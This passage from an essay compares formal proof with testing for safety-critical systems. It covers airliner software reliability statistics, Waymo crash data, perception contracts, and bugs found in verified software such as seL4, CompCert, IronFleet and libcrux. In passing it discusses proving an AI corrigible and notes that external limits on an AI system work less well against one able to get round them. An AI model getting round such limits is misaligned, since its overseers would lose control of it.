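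One argument against relying on theorems also used a bridge. Suppose a designer proves that a bridge will stand as long as the force on it never exceeds some limit, but leaves motion out of the proof. The bridge then collapses from resonance, in which small pushes at the right rhythm build up into large movements. A theorem about machine learning can fail in the same way if it assumes, say, that similar inputs always call for similar outputs. Many useful functions contain an "if" that breaks this assumption. Learning without strong assumptions can require an infeasible amount of data, since sampling just ten values along each of 100 input dimensions would take 10^100 examples.

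A theorem with false assumptions may still be informative. *Why Theorems?*, a defence of mathematical work on AI safety, gives the example of a proof that some software is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down, assuming the world obeys Newtonian physics. That assumption is false, but depending on the details, the proof could still be strong evidence that the software is corrigible in the real world. A critic in the same discussion replies that any approach without repeated correction from reality is bound to miss something crucial. Both can be right, because the proof is useful if the software's corrigibility doesn't depend on the physics the theorem leaves out, and experiments are a good way to check this.

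### Safety factors

The defender's last argument was that safety factors can't be applied to AI. Engineers use them to guard against what they don't know, for example by making a beam twice as strong as it needs to be or choosing a wire that can carry twice the expected current. A safety factor of 2 is typical in many fields. In AI, the defender argued, nobody knows which number to double, or whether turning a setting up or down in any given part of a system will make it safer.

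A safety factor works because the engineer knows that a stronger beam is safer and can calculate how strong it has to be. The factor then covers many kinds of error, including wrong load estimates and flaws in the steel, without anyone having to identify them in advance. A neural network's weights have no comparable property. Making a network larger or giving it twice as much training does not reliably make it safer. The argument is a persuasive explanation of why AI developers have less room for error than civil engineers.

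The lack of a safety factor in an AI design is weaker evidence that the design needs formal proof, because ordinary software has no safety factor either. A sorting program contains no number that a developer could double to protect against a bug, yet people rely on sorting programs that nobody has formally verified, partly because a failure is usually easy to repair. Developers can also leave margins around an AI system, even if they can't leave them inside it. They can give it access to less money or fewer machines than they believe it could safely handle, or require more human approvals than seem necessary. These limits reduce the harm from many kinds of mistake, whatever the cause. They work less well against a system capable of getting round them, and they make the system less useful, so they too put its developers at a competitive disadvantage.

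### Two places to look for flaws

One participant in the 2019 discussion suspected that both sides had overstated the difference between proof and its alternatives. The participant looked for anyone who had clearly made the empirical claim, and the closest match was Yudkowsky's 2012 remark about stable self-modification. Stability is much easier to state formally than the claim that running an AI will be beneficial, and the participant knew of no serious proposal for formalising the latter. Stable self-modification might not even need to be solved in advance, since an AI that reasons about as well as people do could perhaps handle it.

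Even if somebody wrote down a formal definition of "beneficial", there would be no proof that the definition was right. Confidence in it could come only from many competent researchers looking for flaws and finding none. But if such a search can justify confidence in a definition, the participant argued, it can also justify some confidence in an AI design. Researchers could look for flaws in the design directly, and prove or test narrower statements such as the stability of its goals. Given enough resources, they might end up about as confident as they would have been with a proof.

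On this view, proof still has one clear advantage, because the definition would be far smaller than the whole AI and there would be less to search for flaws. A hundred people who spend a year checking ten pages will probably miss less than if they spent it checking an enormous program. But finding the proof might take a great deal of research, and developers would have to restrict themselves to designs simple enough to prove safe, which could leave their AI less capable than its rivals. The participant thought it was too early to say which approach was better.

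The argument is right about where confidence in a specification comes from, and it refutes the idea that proof avoids informal judgement altogether. Its claim of comparable confidence is weaker, since that depends on how likely the searchers are to find a flaw if one exists. One might estimate this likelihood for a ten-page definition from their record with definitions of similar length, but in 2019 nobody had measured it for the design of a large AI system. The effort a proof would take was equally uncertain. Another participant, more hopeful about mathematics, wanted a theory in which one could prove an AI safe under certain assumptions, with experiments, neuroscience and physics used to check those assumptions. Ideally, the actual code would also be formally verified. The sceptic called this plan very optimistic but conceded having no strong argument against it, and didn't want to discourage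 anyone from trying. The 2024 proposals for guaranteed safe AI have a similar structure to this plan.

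## Aircraft software and driverless cars

The sceptic in the 2019 discussion pointed to wind tunnels and crash tests as signs that engineers get most of their confidence from testing. We can check this claim more exactly in aviation and driverless cars, because people in both fields have put numbers on how rare a serious failure should be. From those numbers we can calculate how much testing it would take to confirm that failures are that rare, and compare that with the testing done so far.

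### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known target for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that this target is less extreme than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft might fly about 100 million hours in 30 years. A critical system that only just met the target would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once across the fleet in that time, and each aircraft has many such systems.

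The official target leaves out software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini think is unreasonable. In their view, if engineers put a number on every other risk to the aircraft, they should put one on the risk from software too, and then show that the software meets it.

Testing cannot show that a system fails at most once per billion hours. By the 3/n rule, a 95% bound at that rate takes about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one copy of the system running day and night. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly about a thirtieth of those hours before it retired.

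Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) by calculating how long testers would have to wait to see a failure. Their target was stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. With one copy running, the average wait would be more than 1.1 million years. Ten copies would cut it to 114,000 years and ten thousand copies to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

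The problem does not depend on which school of statistics one prefers. Littlewood and Strigini work through a Bayesian version, which starts from a prior. An assessor with no prior view, who has seen the software run for t₀ hours without failing, should put the chance that it survives another t hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. For even odds of a billion clean hours, the assessor must already have seen a billion. A strong prior belief can replace some of this testing, but then the assessor's confidence comes almost entirely from that belief. In one of their examples, an assessor who wants even odds of a million clean hours but can test for only a thousand has to believe in the million more or less from the start.

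### Extrapolation and redundancy

Testers usually fix the bugs they find, and the falling failure rate can be used to project when a program will reach its target. Butler and Finelli made such a projection with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On their fitted curve, the program would reach the required rate once testers had removed 23 bugs, but the 23rd would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take more than 300,000 years of running at normal speed.

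Testing has diminishing returns because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Running tests faster than real time helps when a system receives inputs infrequently. If it receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's stricter target takes only 1.3 years. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so this approach saves little time.

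A more promising idea comes from hardware, where engineers install several copies of an unreliable part and let them vote. Three identical copies of a program would all contain the same bugs, so the software version of the scheme has separate teams write their own programs from one specification. Suppose each of three versions fails on one execution in a million. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same execution, and so outvote or deadlock the third, is about

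3p² = 3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹².

If the versions failed independently, the problem would be manageable. Testing a single version to one failure in a million executions takes only about three million executions without a failure, or five weeks at one a second. At that rate, a system built from such versions would fail about once in 100 million hours, and versions roughly three times better would meet the airliner target.

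But programmers don't make mistakes independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs each. On average, each version failed on 7 in 10,000 inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain this partly by the fact that some inputs are harder than others. An input that makes one version fail is more likely to be a hard one, so another version is more likely to fail on it too, even if the two teams have never met.

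If versions don't fail independently, testers have to measure how often they fail together, and that rate must itself be as low as the system's target. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and a tester who then concluded that the versions were independent would overstate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence that several versions are more reliable than one. Redundancy therefore has some value, but it doesn't yield a reliability figure that anyone can trust at this level.

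Bev Littlewood and John Rushby later proposed an arrangement that needs a weaker assumption of independence. A complex main system works alongside a backup simple enough that it may contain no faults, perhaps because somebody has proved it correct. The two can fail together only if the main system fails and the backup is faulty. A faultless program succeeds on easy and hard inputs alike, so whether the backup is faulty doesn't depend on how hard the input is, and one can multiply the two probabilities. According to *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, any engineer can calculate the resulting formula. If tests support a failure rate of one in 10,000 for the main system, and there is a 1% chance that the backup is faulty, the combined rate is at most one in a million. This combines proof with testing, but it still relies on informal confidence in the proof, because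 the 1% is a judgement about whether the proof and its specification are sound.

Butler and Finelli also point out that no experiment can settle whether formal verification produces more reliable software than redundancy does at these levels, because the comparison would need the same impossible amount of testing. Littlewood and Strigini expected that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but thought there were no such problems yet in 1993. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, add that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system to suit it.

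### Reliable without proof

Butler and Finelli warned that disasters in life-critical computer systems would almost certainly become more frequent without a major change in methods. Three years later Tony Hoare, whose early work had helped to found the study of program proofs, asked in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996) why such predictions had turned out wrong. He cited an analysis of several thousand deaths attributed to dependence on computers, which found that software errors explained only about ten, mostly from radiation overdoses in cancer treatment. By then aircraft were flying with millions of lines of code, hardly any of it formally proved.

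Aviation's record since then has one very serious exception. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty readings from a single sensor. The software did what its designers had specified, so a proof that the code met its specification would not have prevented the crashes, but a search for flaws in the specification might have.

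The record is generally good partly because certifiers judged how developers made the software instead of asking for a failure rate. The airliner software guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote state that no available method could measure software error rates with enough confidence, so they set no numerical requirement and ask for good practice and documentation instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes very similar wording from a later edition.

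A good process is rather weak statistical evidence that a system is reliable. If we start with no view of a method, and it has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n of its previous uses, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, since the next project may differ from the others in ways that matter, and few methods have a documented record of ten successes at this level of reliability.

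Hoare is more favourable towards process, and thinks the main value of a test is to check the people and methods that produced the code. When a factory finds a defective part, it looks for the fault in the production line, and a software team that treats failures the same way improves everything it writes afterwards. He gives similar credit to design reviews, in which programmers have to convince experienced colleagues that their choices are right. Such care is expensive, and Hoare mentions reports that comprehensive testing of critical space software raised costs fourfold.

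He also thinks that ordinary debugging works better than one would expect, because people use programs in very repetitive ways. A few bugs are in code that users run every day, and testers and early customers soon find them. The rest hardly ever matter. Suppose customers report 100 new errors a year, each so rare that it would recur only once in 5,000 years. The code must then contain about half a million such errors, and correcting every one reported would take a thousand years to reduce the error rate by 20%. It may be better to leave them alone, since each repair can introduce a new error.

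Engineers also reuse old designs and change them in small steps, so that most of a new system has already been in service for years. They can also design systems so that the software doesn't have to be ultra-reliable. Littlewood and Strigini report that under British nuclear guidelines, assessors were never to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. About 30,000 trials without a failure can support that figure, and separate safety mechanisms have to supply the rest of the protection.

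Hoare gives formal proof only a small direct role, but he credits research on proofs with much of what made programs easier to reason about. This includes strict checking of data types, which lets a compiler rule out whole classes of error. In *Software quality* (2018), John D. Cook raises Hoare's question again two decades later, when systems were far larger still.

Hoare explains why software can be reliable, but we can't use his explanation to establish in advance that a particular system is reliable. American telephone switches, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. His explanation also depends on repetitive use and gradual change. Those conditions don't hold when an attacker looks for paths that ordinary users never take, or when a design is radically new and has no years of service to draw on.

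### How many miles would be enough?

Driverless cars have an easier target than airliners because they are judged against human drivers, who fail much more often. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the same reasoning as the 3/n rule to calculate that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

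This minimum assumes that nobody dies. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million. If the cars' death rate is close to the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much easier to measure. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about four million miles without an injury would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving before release could not establish safety with respect to deaths, and that developers would need other methods as well.

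### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, instead began carrying passengers without a human driver long before it had driven enough miles to settle the question of safety, and has gathered most of its evidence in service. Its total had passed 127 million driverless miles by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). By June 2026 Waymo reported 271.3 million, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

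Over that distance Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, Waymo's rate is 0.01 against 0.21 for human drivers, or 95% lower. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* describes an earlier peer-reviewed comparison, over 56 million miles, which found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. The later totals are Waymo's own updates, though Quartz (2026) reports that the research behind them, including work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, has been peer-reviewed.

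The comparison could be wrong because the human figure is an estimate. Waymo has to report every crash with an alleged injury, while people fail to report about 32% of theirs to the police, so the company's researchers raise the human injury rate to compensate. They also adjust for Waymo driving more in some parts of a city than others. Neither adjustment seems able to explain the result. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower. The human rate for serious crashes isn't corrected for underreporting. Waymo's figures imply about 58 serious or fatal crashes for human drivers over the same distance, compared with about three for Waymo. Allowing for chance, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate.

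The claim about injury crashes is therefore well supported for surface streets in these five areas. The comparison excludes freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz note that the cars keep to city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo makes a slightly stronger claim in a September 2026 post, calling it "unequivocal" that at least 841 people avoided injury. That number is the difference between a count and an estimate, so it also has a margin of error.

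Waymo's headline figures group deaths with serious injuries, so they do not show how many people died. If none of the three or so serious crashes was fatal, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. If one was fatal, the bound would be about 1.7. So even a record with no deaths would only just match the national average, which is not the right comparison because it also includes freeways and country roads. It is reasonable to expect fewer deaths from a car with so few serious crashes, but this inference from one kind of harm to another could fail if driverless cars have some rare way of killing people that human drivers don't. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as one possibility, and miles driven without an attacker provide little evidence about that risk.

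The record also combines miles driven by many versions of the software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, so the only way to be sure from testing that the new version is at least as safe is to run it for a long time. Hoare also observed that error rates jump when a new version reaches customers. One can estimate how long a new version would have to drive to support each claim from its own record, using the four million miles a week that Waymo gave as its scale of operation when its record stood at 170 million miles.

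| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed for a 95% bound at that rate | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | Under 2 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | About 4 weeks |
| Death (national rate, 2013) | 0.011 | 275 million | About 16 months |

Waymo does have injury crashes, so in practice the first row would take nearer a week, which is still quick enough to check each new version soon after release. Sixteen months is probably too slow, because another version is likely to arrive first. New vehicles and places raise the same problem. In the summer of 2026 Waymo was trying its system in a new car, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, preparing to drive without a human driver in four more cities, and planning freeway tests in Dallas, none of which the five-city record covers.

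Evidence gathered this way costs the developer little, since passengers pay for the miles, and it builds up about ten times as fast as it would have with Kalra and Paddock's hundred test cars. But passengers and everyone else on the road bear the risk in the meantime. Waymo describes the crash data as a retrospective check and bases its decisions about readiness on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

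### Proving control and measuring perception

Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and his colleagues have tried to prove part of such an argument. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes their work on cars that keep to a lane and aircraft that land themselves. In these vehicles, neural networks estimate things like the distance from the centre of the lane, and a control system uses those estimates to steer. The control system is easier to prove safe than the perception system because engineers understand it well. But the proof needs some guarantee about the estimates, and nobody can specify what a lane or a pedestrian looks like in pixels.

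Mitra's group works around this with a *perception contract*, a statement that the estimate will stay within a set distance of the truth. They assume that control would be safe if the vehicle's perception were perfect, then work out how much perception error the vehicle can tolerate. Nautilus compares this to driving with a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour, so a driver who keeps the needle at least 5 below the limit will never speed.

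The same reasoning applies to keeping a car in its lane. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide drives in a lane 3.6 metres wide, so its centre can be up to 0.9 metres from the middle before a wheel crosses the line. If the controller keeps the estimated distance below 0.5 metres, and the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.3 metres, the true distance can't exceed 0.8 metres. A real proof must also show, from a model of the steering, that the controller can keep the estimate below 0.5 metres. None of this requires understanding how the network estimates the distance from the picture.

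The safety argument then depends on how the 0.3 is established. Mitra describes the guarantee that a particular network stays within its band as statistical, so it comes from measurement. Littlewood and Strigini discuss this kind of dependence as "assumption coverage", the probability that a design assumption holds. A cautious assessor supposes that the system fails whenever the assumption is false. If the proof is sound, the chance of failure is then no greater than the chance that the error leaves the band.

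Suppose testers check 100,000 independent images and find no error above 0.3 metres. They can then be 95% confident that such errors occur in at most about three of every 100,000 images. A car that processes ten images a second sees 36,000 an hour, so the tests can't rule out about one such error every hour. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at most one per billion hours, the testers would need about 100 trillion images with no such error. Even with the proof, the testing required is impractical, which is the problem Butler and Finelli identified.

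This approach does make the amount of testing needed more manageable. An error slightly outside the band on one image rarely causes a crash, and a more elaborate proof might allow for brief lapses. Testers can also collect images much faster than crashes. They can measure how large the error is on each image, as well as whether it is acceptable, so they can see errors approaching the limit before any exceed it. This restores something like the safety margin that software usually lacks. When engineers retrain the network, they have to measure the band again but can keep the proof about control, whereas they would have to restart a crash record more or less from the beginning.

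The measurements still apply only to conditions like those in the tests. An error band measured on clear days may not hold in fog or against a low sun, and someone has to decide which conditions to test. At the time of the Nautilus article, the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing had found in simulation that it improved an aircraft's alignment with the runway. Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aircraft later in 2024. Dragos Margineantu, the company's chief AI technologist, expected the hard part to be judging how uncertain the estimates were, since in his experience most errors come from things people think they know.

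## Flaws found in formally verified software

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini could not yet name a problem for which proof gave practically complete assurance. Since then researchers have written machine-checked proofs about an operating-system kernel, a compiler, several distributed systems and parts of widely used cryptographic libraries. Other people have searched most of these programs for flaws, so we can compare what was proved with what they found.

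### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the machine. A microkernel keeps this part small by leaving as much as possible, including device drivers, to ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described a microkernel of that name with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. They gave what they believed was the first formal proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel follows its specification.

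The proof links three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification describes what each operation does, an executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is the program that runs. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler, which decides what runs next, pick any task that is ready or leave the processor idle. The executable specification requires the scheduler to search through queues in order of priority, and the C code carries out that search with pointers and arrays.

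Klein and colleagues proved that each description *refines* the one above it, meaning that it never does anything the higher one rules out. They defined a relation R between matching states of the two descriptions and proved that

if R(s, σ) holds and the lower description can move from s to s′, then the higher one can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.

As with the sorting program, the rest follows by induction. If the two descriptions start in matching states, they still match after every step the kernel takes.

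In the model, programs running on the kernel can do anything to the memory they can reach, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. If the trusted base is sound, the kernel cannot crash or loop forever, and no malformed request can subvert it. In 2009 the trusted base included the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware, cache management and about 1,200 lines of startup code. The research group behind the kernel has since extended the proof to the compiled binary code and to several security properties, according to Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*.

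Klein and colleagues acknowledge that a cynic could say they have only shown that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the abstract specification is a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation, and that it uses simpler concepts, which makes it easier to reason about. The seL4 project also keeps a suite of functional tests, partly to cover code that the proof assumes is correct.

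### What the proof cost

The seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years to design and write. Its proof took about 20, of which 9 went into general tools and methods and 11 into work specific to seL4. The proof, including its libraries, is 200,000 lines long and covers 7,500 lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof for every line of code.

Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel of this kind would take only 8 person-years, 6 of them for the proof. That is twice what a standard formula predicts for writing such a kernel without a proof. This forecast was for a program of under 10,000 lines. All these figures date from when people wrote proofs by hand, before AI agents began to do it far more cheaply.

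Changing the kernel could take more verification work than the size of the change suggested. Small optimisations needed little new proof. A new operation that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write and less than a week to verify. But a set of larger features, including interrupts, took several months to build and then 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. Changing how programs reply to messages affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke assumptions that other parts of the proof relied on. A developer who redesigns a product every few months would have to keep doing this kind of work, which could be a greater burden than the effort of the original proof.

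The proof also restricted the design. The 2009 kernel was verified for only one processor at a time, because proofs about code running in parallel are much harder. It checks for interrupts, the signals devices send when they need attention, only at a few chosen points. The programmers gave up some common features of C, such as calling a function through a pointer. Klein and colleagues found that these constraints repeatedly led them to a simpler and better design.

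In *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (2018), Toby Murray and Paul van Oorschot ask what such proofs are worth to the people who use the software. They count changes that developers make to ease a proof as side effects, along with the limits that the proof's assumptions place on deployment. For example, the 2009 seL4 proof applied to the kernel on an ARM processor. The team had also adapted the kernel for x86 processors, but nobody had proved that version correct, so its users could not claim the same assurance.

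Designing seL4 for verification slowed it only slightly. Programs on a microkernel do nearly everything by sending messages, so Klein and colleagues measured how long one message takes. seL4 took 224 processor cycles, about 9% more than the 206 taken by a comparable kernel with message code hand-written in assembly. That kernel's ordinary C version took 756. The fast seL4 code was not yet part of the verified kernel, but it used only features that the team knew how to verify. In the 1970s, a UCLA team simplified a kernel enough to attempt a proof, which made it ten times slower.

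Before work on the proof reached the C code in earnest, student projects and work on the x86 version had turned up 16 defects in the code. Work on the proof turned up another 144. Many were typos or misreadings of the specification, but these were often serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. The few student projects were not a determined search for bugs, so these counts don't show that proof finds nine times as many as such a search would.

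### Random programs against a verified compiler

The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler was correct, but compilers often have bugs. Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. A compiler whose output differed from the majority was probably wrong.

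Voting among compilers works only if each test program has a single correct meaning. The C standard leaves the effect of 191 kinds of operation undefined, and much of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding them. Voting also works badly if compilers make the same mistakes, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. However, Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suspect this is because most compiler bugs occur while the compiler is working on its internal version of the program, which differs a lot from one compiler to another.

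Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of eleven compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two major open-source compilers ("Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers", 2011). Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. That included CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning.

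Six of CompCert's mistranslations came from its unverified front end, which reads the C program and prepares it for the proved part. In one case, the compiled program treated −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert reserved memory with an instruction that has only 16 bits for the amount, but the model didn't include this limit, so the compiler sometimes produced instructions with amounts that did not fit. The assembler, which turns the compiler's output into binary code, rejected these instructions. Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes.

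Yang and colleagues found no errors in the part of CompCert that optimises code, where all the other compilers they tested had bugs. Partly in response to their bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the researchers could not find any mistranslations in the development version with Csmith, despite devoting about six years of processor time to the search.

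If each test took ten seconds, six years would allow about 19 million tests. From the search alone, the 3/n rule would then give a rough upper bound of one in six million on the rate of mistranslation. The bound would apply only to programs like those Csmith generates, which at the time had no text strings, recursion or decimal arithmetic. Still, the search and the proof together justify more confidence than either does alone.

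Flaw-finding also helped the unverified compilers, whose developers fixed most of the bugs that Yang and colleagues reported. Across the successive versions of GCC and LLVM that they compared, the rate of crashes on random programs fell at least a thousandfold. A developer without the time or skill to prove a compiler correct could still improve it a great deal this way, though Yang and colleagues kept finding bugs in both GCC and LLVM.

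### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several servers that have to keep their data consistent even when some crash or messages go missing. The rules they follow to do this, called protocols, are hard to get right. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. It found 16. Eleven were at the unverified interface between the proved code and the rest of the machine, three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications.

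Most of the interface bugs came from wrong assumptions about networks and disks. Verdi's code relied on each network read returning a whole request, so a request that arrived in pieces could crash the server. It also erased the old saved copy of its data before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between would lose both. Nine of the 11 interface bugs could make a server crash or hang, a serious failing in systems meant to survive crashes.

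One of the specification bugs was an omission in IronFleet's specification, which did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The code did so anyway, by discarding duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this feature, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that their definition of correctness had never included the requirement, and they added a comment to the code saying so. Even if this is not called a bug, someone who used IronFleet to record payments could have wrongly assumed that verification guaranteed each payment would be recorded exactly once.

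The bugs in the tools could have made the proofs meaningless. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's report before the line reporting that the prover had crashed, and treated the result as a success. Whenever the prover crashed, the build tool would approve any program, even one containing a false assertion. The copy of the prover shipped with IronFleet did crash, because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries. A new user could therefore have seen every proof pass without the prover checking any of them.

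Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no protocol bugs in the three verified prototypes. In a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, the absence of protocol bugs in the prototypes is good evidence that the proofs worked.

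Of the 555 bugs in the same sample of reports, only 12 (about 2%) were protocol bugs, while 390 were in storage and management tools. None of the three proofs covered comparable tools. A protocol bug may do more damage than most, but a developer who proved only the protocol correct would still have nearly all the other bugs to find.

One bug is hard to classify. When a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function generated from proved code ran out of memory on another server and crashed it. The function behaved as the theorem specified, but the theorem did not cover memory use. Fonseca and colleagues count this as an interface bug, though to a user it would look as if the proved code had failed.

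### The case for proving the whole system

Some of these bugs would disappear if the proof covered more of the system. Chlipala argues in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* for proofs that cover everything from the hardware up. When researchers verify two neighbouring components and join the proofs, the description of the interface between them no longer has to be trusted, because any important error in it would make the joint proof fail. For example, a CompCert proof that included the assembler would not have gone through until somebody added the missing 16-bit limit.

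Chlipala also argues that even a modest theorem can improve security. For a program that finds the shortest route through a network, one could prove that it returns the shortest route, or only that every point in the list it returns belongs to the network. A buffer overflow, a common flaw that lets an attacker write to memory that should be off limits, would make even the weaker theorem false, because the attacker could make the program return anything. Proving almost any theorem about what the program returns therefore rules out such attacks.

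This helps with incomplete specifications only when the omitted behaviour would also break the theorem. IronFleet's server could repeat a request without violating its specification. Chlipala gives the example of Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that extract secrets by measuring how long a processor takes to do something. A theorem that ignores time does not rule them out. Chlipala proposes including timing and hardware in the proof, but this makes the proof larger, and someone still has to realise that timing matters before they can include it.

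Smaller proved components are already in mass-market software. Chlipala's project, Fiat Cryptography, generates arithmetic code together with proofs of its correctness, and Google Chrome uses the code to set up most of its secure connections. An expensive proof is much easier to justify for a small routine that rarely changes and that billions of connections rely on than for a product that changes every week.

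### The libcrux dispute

In 2026 a dispute over libcrux, a cryptographic library, raised the question of whether anyone had checked its proofs. Its developer, Cryspen, writes the code in the programming language Rust and translates parts of it into F*, a language for machine-checked proofs. The library includes ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key, which is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers.

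In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda reported that the library's code for digital signatures produced different keys on different machines from the same starting value. The cause was an unverified substitute for an instruction that some processors lack. On 5 February 2026 the cryptography firm Symbolic Software described this case and reported several new flaws in Cryspen's libraries. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) explains that in one of them, a message counter went back to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. This overflow, of the same kind as the binary search bug, would make the code reuse numbers that must never repeat, which can let an attacker read messages.

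A week later, Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, responded in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He agreed that verified libraries can contain bugs and took the blame for the faulty substitute. In his experience bugs appear in the unverified parts, and he wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux so far. As support, he cited the history of an older library, HACL*. It has about 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified code, plus 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, while users more often found bugs in the connecting code.

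The same day, Symbolic Software claimed to have found three bugs in the verified code. Its *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*, which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", describes two errors in the ML-KEM specification and one false step in a proof.

One of the specification errors is simple enough to check by hand. ML-KEM compresses numbers below 3,329 to d binary digits. To decompress a number x, one multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. A programmer does the rounding by adding half the divisor before dividing and then dropping the remainder, so the correct formula and the one in the specification are

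correct: (3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d

specification: (3329x + 1664) / 2^d.

The 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down. It is correct for compression, which divides by 3,329, and someone seems to have copied it from there. If d is 1 and x is 0, the correct answer is 0, but the specification gives 832.

The other specification error is a missing conversion, so the specification adds numbers that are in two incompatible forms. The false proof step is that every value in a list fits in one binary digit, when the values can be anything from 0 to 4,095. Symbolic Software says that the running code is correct where the two specifications are wrong.

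These errors survived because nobody ran the relevant proofs. By default, the build system accepted certain slow files without checking them, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that changed this setting. Cryspen's documentation still listed the file with the false step as fully verified. This is hard to reconcile with Bhargavan's statement that all the code must be verified again before anyone can merge a change.

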